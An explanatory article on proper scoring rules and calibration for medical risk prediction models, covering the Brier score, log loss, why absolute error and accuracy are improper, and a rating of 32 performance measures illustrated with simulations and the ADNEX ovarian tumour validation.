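# Proper Scoring Rules and Calibration Assessment for Risk Prediction Models

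## What does a predicted risk claim, and how is it checked?

A risk prediction model estimates the probability of an event from a person's characteristics. In medicine, the event may be something the person already has, such as a malignant tumour, or something that may happen later, such as a heart attack within ten years. The model can be a regression equation with a few terms or a neural network that takes electrocardiograms as input. Doctors use the probabilities to choose treatments and to tell patients what to expect. For example, couples considering in vitro fertilisation can get an estimate of their chance of a live birth. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, point out that a strong overestimate gives these couples false hope, however well the model separates treatments that succeed from treatments that fail. The probabilities themselves therefore need checking,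 which is less simple than checking a yes-or-no diagnosis.

### One person's outcome

Suppose a model gives a woman with an ovarian tumour a 30% risk of cancer. That risk allows for three malignant tumours in ten such cases, so neither a benign nor a malignant result would show that the prediction was wrong. A single case can disprove a predicted risk only if that risk is exactly 0 or exactly 1.

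A person's predicted risk describes a group. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, define it as the probability of the event among people with the same values of the predictors, the characteristics that the model takes as input. Two patients who match on every predictor can have different outcomes without invalidating the prediction.

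Nobody has a single true individual risk, because each person belongs to countless groups and the choice of predictors determines which group the risk is calculated from. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Philip Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) illustrates it with Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam. Karl's risk of failing could be the share of his other exams that he fails, or the share of other students who fail statistics. Both figures are reasonable, and they typically differ. Dawid sees little evidence that the figure settles down as more information about Karl is added. Such evidence would be hard to collect, because the group of people who match Karl in every detail shrinks until only he is left.

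Data can, however, contradict a model's average prediction for a group. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) argues that if the average outcome in a large group differs from the average implied by the model's predictions, the model must be wrong. Dawid adds that this check compares forecasts with what happened, so it requires no belief in "true probabilities".

### Predicted risk, true risk and the calibration function

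Three quantities need to be kept apart.

The predicted risk, p, is the model's estimate of the probability that a person will have the event. The true risk, q, is the probability of the event given the model's inputs, so a model that uses only age and a model that uses age and a blood test can have different values of q for the same person. We can't observe q directly, but we use it to define proper performance measures. A measure is proper if, on average, no other prediction can score better than the true risk.

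The calibration function, g(p), is the proportion of events among all the people to whom the model gives the predicted risk p. These people may have different characteristics, and g(p) is the average of their true risks. When g(p) = p for every predicted risk, then, for example, one in five people with a predicted risk of 0.2 has the event.

It is tempting to conclude that each person's p then equals their q. A small case shows why this fails. Take a population in which half the people carry some marker and have a true risk of 0.5, while the other half lack it and have a true risk of 0.1. The prevalence, the proportion of people with the event, is 0.3. Now take a model that has the marker as its only input but gives it a weight of zero, so that everyone gets a predicted risk of 0.3. Among the people with that predicted risk, the proportion of events is

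g(0.3) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3,

so g(p) = p holds exactly. Yet p is wrong by 0.2 for every single person, too low for the carriers and too high for the rest.

In Dawid's weather example, it rains on half of all days. A forecaster who always announces 50% passes this check, even if the rain falls strictly every other day and could be predicted from the calendar. A forecaster who only ever says 0% or 100% and is always right also passes. Predictions can therefore match observed proportions whether the forecaster knows almost nothing or everything about individual cases.

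### A data set to work with

A small invented data set illustrates the measures with numbers a reader can check by hand. A model has given each of 1,000 people one of three predicted risks, and their outcomes are known.

| Predicted risk p | People | With the event | Without the event | Observed proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 50 | 450 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 120 | 180 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
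| Total | 1,000 | 270 | 730 | 0.27 |

The last column estimates the calibration function at the three values the model predicts. The prediction matches the observed proportion at 0.1, is too low at 0.3, and is too high at 0.6.

The middle row also shows that a group's outcomes can be strong evidence against a predicted risk even when no single outcome would be surprising. If the 300 people in that row each had a risk of 0.3, about 90 of them would have the event, with a standard deviation of √(300 × 0.3 × 0.7), or roughly 8. In the data, 120 did. Chance very rarely produces a gap of nearly four standard deviations, so the predicted risk of 0.3 is almost certainly too low for this group.

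Researchers usually assess three aspects of predicted risks. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed proportions. Discrimination is the extent to which people with the event get higher predicted risks than people without it. Overall performance is how close the predicted risks are to the actual outcomes, coded as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. It reflects both calibration and discrimination.

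The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every possible cut-off for calling someone "high risk", the curve plots the share of people with the event who fall above the cut-off against the share of people without the event who do. The area is the probability that a random person with the event has a higher predicted risk than a random person without it, so it can be calculated as the share of such pairs in which this is true.

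In the invented data there are 270 × 730 = 197,100 pairs of one person with the event and one without. The order is right in these pairs:

- a person with the event at 0.3 and one without it at 0.1: 120 × 450 = 54,000 pairs
- a person with the event at 0.6 and one without it at 0.1 or 0.3: 100 × (450 + 180) = 63,000 pairs

That makes 117,000. In another 50 × 450 + 120 × 180 + 100 × 100 = 54,100 pairs, both people have the same predicted risk. Such ties count as half, since a coin toss would pick the right person half the time. So

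AUROC = (117,000 + 54,100 / 2) / 197,100 = 144,050 / 197,100 ≈ 0.731.

A model with no ability to discriminate has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that discriminates perfectly has an AUROC of 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks. If the model had given these same people risks of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.06, the AUROC would still be 0.731, even though the predictions would be far too low.

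### Four levels of calibration

Calibration comes in degrees, and some of them use the logit of the predicted risk. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, log(p / (1 − p)). It is 0 at p = 0.5, negative below and positive above. The invented model's three predicted risks have logits of about −2.20, −0.85 and 0.41. The logit of the predicted risk is also called the linear predictor, because in a logistic regression model it equals a constant plus a weighted sum of the predictors. A random forest or a neural network need not contain such a sum, but one can still take the logit of its predicted risks, as the R package CalibrationCurves does.

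Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, distinguish four levels, each stricter than the one before.

*Mean calibration*, or calibration-in-the-large, requires only that the average predicted risk equal the overall event proportion. The invented model comes close, with an average predicted risk of 0.26 and an event proportion of 0.27, because its errors at predicted risks of 0.3 and 0.6 partly cancel.

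*Weak calibration* also requires that the predicted risks be, overall, neither too extreme nor too moderate. A logistic model of the outcome on the linear predictor measures this with a calibration intercept, which should be 0, and a calibration slope, which should be 1.

*Moderate calibration* means that g(p) = p for every predicted risk p, which is what most people mean by "calibrated". Researchers assess it by comparing a calibration curve, which is an estimate of g(p), with the diagonal. The invented model fails at this level.

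*Strong calibration* requires the predicted risk to equal the event proportion (p = q) for every combination of predictor values.

Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues used simulated patients to show that a model can meet one level of calibration and fail a stricter one. In one simulation, the outcome depended on the logarithm of a continuous predictor such as a blood marker, but the model used the raw value. The model had perfect weak calibration on the data used to build it, but its flexible calibration curve strayed from the diagonal. In another, they gave a model two weights that were too large and two that were too small, and tested it on 10 million patients. The calibration curve lay on the diagonal, but the points for individual combinations of predictor values were scattered around it. That model is moderately but not strongly calibrated, as is a model that gives everybody the prevalence.

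Strong calibration would be ideal for telling a particular patient her risk, but it is nearly impossible to check. The simulations had four predictors with three values each, which gives 81 combinations. In a sample of 100 patients, many combinations occurred in only one patient, so the observed proportion could only be 0 or 1. With a continuous predictor such as age in the model, every patient may have a different combination, and a single outcome gives almost no information about a probability. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues call strong calibration utopian and advise modellers to aim for moderate calibration.

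### Whose outcomes to use

A model looks better on the data used to build it than it will on other data. A logistic regression model fitted by maximum likelihood, the standard method, has perfect weak calibration on its development data, because its calibration intercept is 0 and its slope is 1 by construction. A fair check needs a validation sample, a group of people with known outcomes whose data were not used to fit the model.

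Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, distinguish internal from external validation. Internal validation tests the model in the population that supplied the development data. Developers may hold back part of the data, fit the model repeatedly while leaving out a different part each time (cross-validation), or refit it on random resamples of the data (bootstrapping). This mainly reveals overfitting, where a model fits chance patterns in its development data. External validation tests whether the model also predicts well for new patients from a later period or another place.

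Calibration often worsens when a model is used in a new setting, for reasons unrelated to how well the model was developed. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues cite a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in 7 countries, where 26% of patients at specialist oncology centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. Predicted risks that are right on average at the oncology centres can easily be too high at the others, unless the predictors account for the difference. Equipment, definitions and standards of care also differ between hospitals and change over time. Van Calster and colleagues therefore treat a single external validation as evidence about one place and time, and object to calling any model "validated" because of it.

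### The ADNEX validation

An external validation of the ADNEX model provides a real example alongside the invented data. ADNEX, short for Assessment of Different NEoplasias in the adneXa (the ovaries and the tissue around them), estimates before surgery the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. According to the review *Molecular Biomarkers for the Early Detection of Ovarian Cancer*, it combines six ultrasound features with the woman's age, the level of the protein CA125 in her blood and the type of centre that examines her. Its developers used data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012.

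Surgeons at an oncology centre can use the predicted risk to choose between advanced and conservative surgery, and doctors elsewhere can use it to decide whether to refer the woman to an oncology centre. If the predicted risk is too low, a woman with cancer may have too limited an operation, and if it is too high, a woman with a benign tumour may have unnecessary major surgery.

The validation sample contains 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 (49%) had a malignant tumour. *Comparison of the ADNEX and ROMA risk prediction models*, the original study report, describes them as consecutive patients with a tumour scheduled for surgery at five oncology centres and one other centre in four countries. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues reused the data to compare 32 performance measures in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), later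 published in a journal as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). They posted their code and each woman's predicted risk and outcome, so anyone can recalculate the results.

Two features of the sample limit how far its results apply to other patients. Every woman was already due for surgery, so the sample cannot show how ADNEX performs in women whose doctors would rather monitor the tumour than remove it. Malignancy was also nearly twice as common as the 26% at the oncology centres in the 17-centre study, so an average predicted risk that suits one group would not suit the other.

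## What makes a scoring rule proper?

Nobody can observe a person's true risk, so a performance measure has to favour a model that predicts the true risks while relying only on predicted risks and outcomes. Some plausible formulas can give a better score to a model whose risks are wrong, and an analyst who uses one to compare models may well pick a worse model.

### Penalties and their expected value

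A scoring rule S(p, y) assigns a penalty to a single predicted risk p, given the outcome y (1 or 0). Lower penalties are better. If the penalty is the squared difference (p − y)², a predicted risk of 0.3 receives a penalty of 0.49 when the event occurs and 0.09 when it does not.

A single penalty tells us little, for the same reason that a single outcome does. What matters is the average over many people who share the same true risk q. A proportion q of them have the event, so the expected penalty is

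E(p, q) = q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0).

The rule is proper if no predicted risk has a lower expected penalty than the true risk:

E(q, q) ≤ E(p, q) for every p and q between 0 and 1.

A scoring rule is proper if predicting the true risk gives the best expected penalty, and strictly proper if every other prediction gives a worse one. A rule that is proper but not strictly proper is semi-proper, meaning that some wrong predictions tie with the true risk.

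Multiplying every penalty by the same positive number, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, does not change whether a scoring rule is proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call two rules that differ only in these ways equivalent. Some authors flip the sign and treat the score as a reward, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) do in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, so that the highest score is the best.

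### Two strictly proper rules

The Brier score is the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome. Its expected value for people with true risk q is

E(p, q) = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

When the true risk is q and the model predicts p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the prediction. It is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. Even a model that predicts the true risk exactly has an expected score of q(1 − q), because the outcome is uncertain.

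We can check the formula on the invented data set, where the model predicted 0.3 for 300 people and 120 of them had the event. If we treat the observed proportion of 0.4 as their true risk, the formula gives 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.25. Averaging the penalties directly gives the same result, (120 × 0.49 + 180 × 0.09) / 300 = 0.25. Only 0.01 of this comes from the wrong prediction.

Log loss uses a different penalty: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. That is −log p if the event occurs and −log(1 − p) if it does not. The expected penalty for a prediction p exceeds the expected penalty for the true risk by

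q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which information theory uses to measure how far one probability distribution is from another. To show that it is never negative, we need one fact about logarithms: log x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Flip the sign of the divergence and apply that fact to each term:

q log(p/q) + (1 − q) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ (p − q) + ((1 − p) − (1 − q)) = 0.

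The two sides are equal only if p/q = 1, so log loss is strictly proper too. (If q is 0 or 1, one term of the expected penalty drops out and the other is lowest at p = q.)

A strictly proper rule cannot give all uninformative models the same score. In the invented data, 27% of people have the event. A model that predicts 0.27 for everybody has a Brier score of 0.27 × 0.73 ≈ 0.197, and one that predicts 0.5 for everybody has 0.25, although neither distinguishes between any two people. Meteorologists have wanted scores that rate such forecasts equally, a property they call equitability. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, proved that no score that averages separate penalties can have both properties, and they consider properness more important.

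### Why absolute error fails

The absolute difference |p − y| looks like an equally sensible penalty, and it is easier to explain than a square. Its expected value is

E(p, q) = q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + (1 − 2q)p.

For a fixed true risk q, the expected absolute error of a prediction p is q + (1 − 2q)p. This is a straight line in p, so the lowest expected penalty is always at p = 0 or p = 1. With q = 0.3, the truthful prediction of 0.3 has an expected penalty of 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42, while a prediction of 0 has an expected penalty of only 0.30. The best prediction under absolute error is 0 whenever the true risk is below one half and 1 whenever it is above one half.

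Average absolute error can increase even when a model improves. Suppose someone corrects the invented model by raising the predicted risk of the 300 people from 0.3 to the observed 0.4. Their average absolute error rises from 0.46 to 0.48, while their Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.24.

Penalizing large gaps more steeply does not by itself make a scoring rule proper. In *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, Prati and Johari (2026) worked out when a penalty that depends only on the size of the gap between prediction and outcome is proper. The slope of the penalty at a gap t, divided by t, must be the same for a gap of t and a gap of 1 − t. The squared gap has slope 2t, so the ratio is always 2. The absolute gap has slope 1 and ratio 1/t, which fails the condition and favours predictions that are too extreme. The cubed gap has slope 3t² and ratio 3t, which also fails but favours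 predictions that are too moderate. For a true risk of 0.3, the prediction with the lowest expected cubed error is about 0.40.

Jolliffe and Stephenson give a condition that also covers penalties of other forms. Raising p slightly above the true risk increases the penalty for people without the event and reduces it for people with the event. At p = q these two effects have to cancel out, which means that

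(1 − q) × (slope of S(p, 0) at q) = −q × (slope of S(p, 1) at q).

The penalties for events and non-events therefore have to match. Either of absolute error's penalties could be part of a proper rule if it were paired with a different one. *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules* (2026) proves that any penalty for events that never rises as p rises can be paired with a penalty for non-events to make a proper rule. Absolute error uses 1 − p for events, and the condition above gives −log(1 − p) − p as the matching penalty for non-events. With this pair and a true risk of 0.3, the expected penalty is lowest at a prediction of 0.3.

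### Where proper rules come from

There are infinitely many proper scoring rules, and all of them come from one construction, named after the statistician Leonard Savage. For a yes-or-no outcome, this construction requires only a curve and its tangent lines.

For a fixed predicted risk p, the expected penalty E(p, q) is a straight line in the true risk q, running from S(p, 0) at q = 0 to S(p, 1) at q = 1. If the rule is proper, the lowest line at any given q is the one for the prediction p = q. Its height there, H(q), is the expected penalty for predicting the true risk. H is concave, curving downwards like a dome, because it is the lower edge of a set of straight lines. The line for p is a tangent to H, since it touches H at q = p and never passes below it.

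The construction also works in reverse. Draw any dome over the interval from 0 to 1, draw the tangent at p, and read off its height at the two ends:

S(p, 1) = H(p) + (1 − p)H′(p),
S(p, 0) = H(p) − pH′(p),

where H′(p) is the slope of the dome at p. The resulting rule has to be proper. At the true risk q, the tangent drawn at q has height H(q), and every other tangent is at least as high, because a dome never rises above its tangents. If the dome has no straight stretches, every other tangent is strictly higher there and the rule is strictly proper.

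For the Brier score, the lowest expected penalty at true risk p is H(p) = p(1 − p), a dome-shaped curve. At p = 0.3 the curve has height 0.21 and slope 0.4. The tangent there has height 0.21 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.09 at p = 0 and 0.21 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.49 at p = 1. These are the penalties for a prediction of 0.3 when the event does not occur and when it does. If the true risk is 0.4, the expected penalty is 0.25 for predicting 0.3 (the tangent's height) and 0.24 for predicting 0.4 (the curve's height), a difference of 0.01.

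Other domes give other rules. In the table, r stands for √(p² + (1 − p)²).

| Rule | Dome H(p) | Penalty if the event occurs | Penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | p(1 − p) | (1 − p)² | p² |
| Log loss | −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) | −log p | −log(1 − p) |
| Spherical | 1 − r | 1 − p/r | 1 − (1 − p)/r |

The dome for log loss is Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. Its slope is log((1 − p)/p), so the penalty for an event is

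−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(1 − p) − (1 − p) log p = −log p.

The spherical rule, which originated in psychology, divides the probability given to the actual outcome by r, the length of the vector (p, 1 − p). Its dome has slope (1 − 2p)/r, and the same substitution gives the penalties in the table.

Texts that treat scores as rewards flip the graph upside down, so the function is convex instead of concave. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), for example, shows a convex curve with a tangent line beneath it at a reported probability of 0.4.

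A dome with straight sides and a kink, such as the tent-shaped H(p) = min(p, 1 − p), gives a semi-proper rule. All predictions below 0.5 share one tangent, so 0.1 and 0.4 get the same penalty, which is 0 if there is no event and 1 if there is. This rule counts wrong classifications at a cut-off of 0.5. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) explains why such rules are proper. The penalty is the actual loss from the action that would have the lowest average loss if the predicted risk were right, and no prediction can lead to a lower average loss than the true risk. The Brier score and log loss are weighted averages of rules of this kind over all cut-offs, which matters when assessing which decisions a model supports.

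### Brier score or log loss?

Since the true risks win under both rules, the choice between them matters only for models that are wrong, which in practice means all models. The most visible difference is the penalty for a confident mistake. Suppose the event occurs in someone with a low predicted risk:

| Predicted risk | Brier penalty | Log loss penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
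| 0.001 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite |

The Brier penalty never exceeds 1. Log loss has no upper limit, and a single event in a person with a predicted risk of 0 makes the average for the whole sample infinite. A random forest can produce such a prediction if it reports the share of its trees voting for the event, because that share is 0 when no tree does. Analysts can replace the 0 with a tiny number, but the result then depends on the number they choose. For a person who has the event, the penalty is 9.2 with 0.0001 and 13.8 with 0.000001.

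Unbounded penalties also make score estimates noisier. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, estimated scores when a model's output shows only whether each predicted risk exceeds a randomly chosen cut-off. This restriction adds at most 1/3 to the variance per person for the Brier score, but the added variance for log loss has no limit when the model makes confident errors.

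The rules also differ in how they penalize errors at low risks. Suppose the true risk is 0.01 and the model predicts 0.001, a tenfold underestimate. Predicting the true risk would give an expected Brier score of 0.0099 and an expected log loss of 0.056. The underestimate raises the expected Brier score by 0.009² = 0.000081, less than 1%, and the expected log loss by 0.0141, about 25%. If the model instead predicts 0.019, an overestimate of 0.009, the expected Brier score rises by the same 0.000081, but the expected log loss rises by only 0.0026.

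If a predicted risk differs from the true risk q by d, the expected Brier score rises by d², whatever the value of q. Expected log loss rises by about d²/(2q(1 − q)) when d is small, so it penalizes a small error about 25 times as heavily at a true risk of 1% as at 50%.

These differences can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose 90 of 9,000 people in a low-risk group have the event (1%), as do 200 of 1,000 people in a high-risk group (20%). Model A predicts a risk of 0.001 for the low-risk group, which is ten times too low, and the correct 0.20 for the high-risk group. Model B predicts the correct 0.01 for the low-risk group and 0.25 for the high-risk group, which is somewhat too high.

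| | Low-risk group, observed 0.01 | High-risk group, observed 0.20 | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.02498 | 0.1131 |
| Model B | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.02516 | 0.1011 |

Model A has the better Brier score and model B has the better log loss. The rankings differ mostly because of the 90 events in the low-risk group. These events add almost the same amount to each model's total Brier penalty, 89.8 for model A and 88.2 for model B. They add 622 to model A's log loss, over half of the 1,131 total, but only 414 to model B's.

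More data would not resolve this disagreement, since the observed proportions in this example already equal the true risks. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, and *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that such disagreements are not uncommon in practice. The sensible choice of rule depends on which errors do harm. If doctors use the model to decide who can safely go home without further tests, predicting a risk of 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100 could be a serious mistake, and log loss is the better guide. If the only decision is whether to operate on people with a risk of around 20%, the error in model B matters more.

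### From forecasters' beliefs to models' estimates

Scoring rules began as a way to keep weather forecasters honest. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worried that forecasters who knew how they would be scored might end up "playing the system" instead of saying what they expected. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) set out his solution, now called the Brier score. He added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his version runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the one used today for yes-or-no outcomes. In his example of ten forecasts, three of them followed by rain, the forecaster scored 0.19. Always forecasting 30% would have scored 0.42, and always forecasting 20% would have scored 0.44.

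Brier also grouped 85 forecasts by their stated probability and compared those probabilities with how often it rained in each group. He concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale. He treated this calibration check as separate from the score.

I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952. In 1956 John McCarthy stated the condition for properness in its modern form and described all the rules that satisfy it when the outcome has a finite number of possible values. According to Gneiting and Raftery (2007), Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy apparently coined the term "proper" in 1968. Savage (1971) used these rules as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (Hendrickson and Buehler, 1971) extended McCarthy's result using the mathematics of convex functions. Gneiting and Raftery (2007) gave a simpler theorem that covers outcomes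 of any kind, including continuous ones such as temperature.

In most of this work, q is what a forecaster believes. A strictly proper rule removes the incentive to report any other number, if the forecaster wants the best expected score. Forecasting platforms still use the rules this way. Good Judgment Open scores participants with the Brier score and Metaculus with the logarithmic score. Jolliffe and Stephenson object to calling q the "true probability" in this setting, since two forecasters can hold different beliefs about the same event.

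For a risk prediction model, q is the true risk rather than a forecaster's private belief, but the algebra is the same. An improper measure can lead to a model with wrong risks even if everybody involved is honest, because the people who build and choose models, or software that tries thousands of settings, may pick the one with the best score.

Ferrer and Ramos go further and object to any talk of a true distribution outside simulations, because nobody can know it. They prefer to speak of a reference distribution, which in practice is usually the sample at hand. The proofs still hold, since they work for any value of q, but the objection affects how to interpret a score. A low average penalty is evidence about people like those in the sample, so the sample must represent the patients who will get the predictions well.

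### Fitting a model with a proper score

The same property makes a strictly proper score a sound criterion for fitting a model. A developer fits a model by choosing the weights that give the lowest average penalty in the development data. As the data grow, that average approaches the expected penalty, and Waghmare and Ziegel show that across a whole population only the true risk for each set of inputs reaches the minimum. If some choice of weights gives the true risks, the fitted model's predictions will therefore approach those risks as the sample grows, under fairly mild conditions.

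Minimising log loss is equivalent to maximum likelihood estimation, and developers of neural networks use the same criterion under the name cross-entropy. Absolute error would be a poor substitute because minimising it in a large group with a true risk of 0.3 and no further information would give a predicted risk of 0, whereas minimising log loss or the Brier score would give 0.3.

None of this guarantees good calibration in new data. Often no choice of weights gives the true risks, as in the simulation where the model used a predictor's raw value. Fitting then selects the weights with the best score, and these can differ between proper scores. Of models A and B above, for example, A has the lower Brier score and B has the lower log loss.

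Development samples are also finite, so a model can memorise their outcomes. If a model has so many inputs that no two patients in the sample are alike, a flexible fitting method can give a risk of 1 to everyone who had the event and 0 to everyone who did not. The Brier score and log loss in those data are then both zero, the best possible values. If a new patient given a risk of 0 has the event, however, the log loss in the new data is infinite.

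Even a perfect fit to unlimited data applies only to the population the data came from. A model with no inputs, fitted with any strictly proper score at the oncology centres of the 17-centre ovarian tumour study, would give every patient a risk of about 0.26, the prevalence there. At the other centres, where the prevalence was 10%, its Brier score would be 0.16² + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.1156, whereas predicting 0.10 for everyone would score 0.09. The model's score at the oncology centres would not reveal this difference.

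## Which common performance measures are proper?

The Brier score and log loss each average one proper penalty per person, so they are also proper for a whole sample. *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (Byrne, 2015) shows that any sum of proper scores is proper, even when one person's outcome is linked to another's.

AUROC compares pairs of people, the calibration slope is a regression coefficient, and the F1 score is a ratio of counts. Like many popular measures, these are not averages of scores for individual people, so the definition of properness has to apply to the sample as a whole. To find a measure's expected value for n people with known true risks, we draw each person's outcome at random according to their true risk, calculate the measure from the predicted risks and the outcomes, and average it over many repetitions. The measure is proper if no other set of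 predicted risks has a better expected value than the true risks. For measures with a target instead of a best direction, "better" means closer to the target. For example, the O:E ratio (observed events divided by the sum of the predicted risks) should be 1.

A measure can be proper only if the predictions do not depend on the outcomes. Otherwise, predictions copied from each person's outcome would score better than the true risks, even on the Brier score.

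### Ratings of 32 measures

Van Calster and colleagues rated 32 measures by this standard.

| Rating | Measures |
|---|---|
| Strictly proper (10) | Brier score, scaled Brier score, log-likelihood, log loss, three R² measures (McFadden, Cox–Snell, Nagelkerke), ECE, ICI, ECI |
| Semi-proper (9) | AUROC, partial AUROC, area under the precision–recall curve, O:E ratio, calibration intercept, calibration slope, net benefit, standardised net benefit, expected cost |
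| Improper (13) | Discrimination slope, mean absolute error, accuracy, balanced accuracy, Youden index, diagnostic odds ratio, kappa, F1, Matthews correlation coefficient, sensitivity, specificity, positive predictive value, negative predictive value |

These ratings come from the 2024 preprint, which also assesses whether each measure describes either statistical performance or the quality of decisions, without mixing the two. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, 14 meet one, and F1 meets neither. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, has the same totals.

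Most of the strictly proper measures are versions of the Brier score or log loss. The scaled Brier score is the proportional reduction in Brier score compared with predicting the prevalence for everyone. ECE, ICI and the estimated calibration index (ECI) instead summarise the gap between predicted risks and observed proportions. Their rating is incorrect, as the last part of this section explains.

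### The true model against ten altered ones

To illustrate the ratings, Van Calster and colleagues simulated data with known true risks. Each person had four predictors with a standard normal distribution and a correlation of 0.4 between any two. The true model was logistic, with an intercept of −1 and coefficients of 0.74, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.18, which gives a prevalence of 0.304 and an AUROC of 0.746. In each of 2,000 data sets of 1,000 people, they compared the true model with ten altered versions. People with a predicted risk of at least 0.1 counted as high risk.

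Five of the altered models shift or stretch the logit of the true risk. Three others push risks towards 0 or 1 by dividing true risks below a boundary by ten and, for those above it, dividing the distance to 1 by ten. With the boundary at 0.5, a true risk of 0.3 becomes 0.03 and one of 0.6 becomes 0.96. One model adds or subtracts 0.04 at random, except for risks very close to 0 or 1, and one uses 0.74 instead of 0.18 as the coefficient of the second predictor.

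| Model | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy | F1 | Discrimination slope | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 0.177 | 0.746 | 0.408 | 0.500 | 0.163 | 0.354 |
| Logit + 0.75 | 0.200 | 0.746 | 0.331 | 0.475 | 0.182 | 0.403 |
| Logit − 1 | 0.203 | 0.746 | 0.611 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.319 |
| Logit ÷ 1.3 | 0.179 | 0.746 | 0.336 | 0.477 | 0.138 | 0.377 |
| Logit × 2 | 0.190 | 0.746 | 0.631 | 0.562 | 0.216 | 0.302 |
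| Logit × 2 − 1 | 0.212 | 0.746 | 0.708 | 0.551 | 0.155 | 0.291 |
| Pushed apart at 0.1 | 0.442 | 0.746 | 0.408 | 0.500 | 0.140 | 0.544 |
| Pushed apart at 0.304 | 0.270 | 0.746 | 0.678 | 0.563 | 0.320 | 0.328 |
| Pushed apart at 0.5 | 0.232 | 0.746 | 0.737 | 0.437 | 0.231 | 0.282 |
| Random ± 0.04 | 0.180 | 0.737 | 0.414 | 0.499 | 0.163 | 0.354 |
| Wrong coefficient | 0.185 | 0.733 | 0.467 | 0.517 | 0.200 | 0.347 |

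The true model has the lowest Brier score, as it must because that score is proper. Its accuracy, the share of people whose label of high or low risk matches their outcome, is only 0.408, and seven of the ten altered models have higher accuracy. Choosing among the eleven models by accuracy would select the one that moves predicted risks away from 0.5, which has an accuracy of 0.737. Its Brier score is 0.232, worse than the 0.212 obtained by giving everyone the prevalence as their predicted risk.

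### Why accuracy and F1 fail

For a person with true risk q, a "high risk" label is correct with probability q and a "low risk" label with probability 1 − q. Accuracy is therefore highest when only people with a true risk above 0.5 are labeled high risk. The simulation uses a threshold of 0.1, so a person with a true risk of 0.3 is labeled high risk if the model predicts that risk correctly, and the label is right only 30% of the time. If the model understates the risk as 0.03, the person is labeled low risk, and the label is right 70% of the time.

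The model that pushes risks apart at 0.5 predicts a risk below 0.1 for everyone whose true risk is between 0.1 and 0.5. Its predictions cross 0.1 exactly where the true risks cross 0.5, so its accuracy at a threshold of 0.1 equals the true model's accuracy at a threshold of 0.5. When the threshold is 0.5 for every model, none of the altered models is more accurate than the true model, though three tie with it.

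Accuracy counts a missed event and a false alarm equally, but a threshold of 0.1 makes sense only if missing an event is nine times as bad as a false alarm. For example, doctors often use a 10% threshold for ADNEX, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one performed on a woman with cancer. At that threshold, the model labelled 578 of the 894 women as high risk, missing 20 cancers and raising 164 false alarms, for an accuracy of 0.794.

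ADNEX's risks were too low in this sample, so Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated them with a logistic model. The Brier score improved from 0.133 to 0.118, but accuracy fell to 0.691 and F1 fell from 0.818 to 0.756. The reported sensitivity and specificity imply that the recalibrated model missed about 7 cancers and raised about 269 false alarms. It found 13 more cancers than the original model but raised 105 more false alarms. If missing one cancer is as bad as nine false alarms, the recalibrated model is better, since 13 × 9 = 117 is more than 105. Accuracy fell because it weights both errors equally, and the recalibrated model classified 92 fewer patients correctly.

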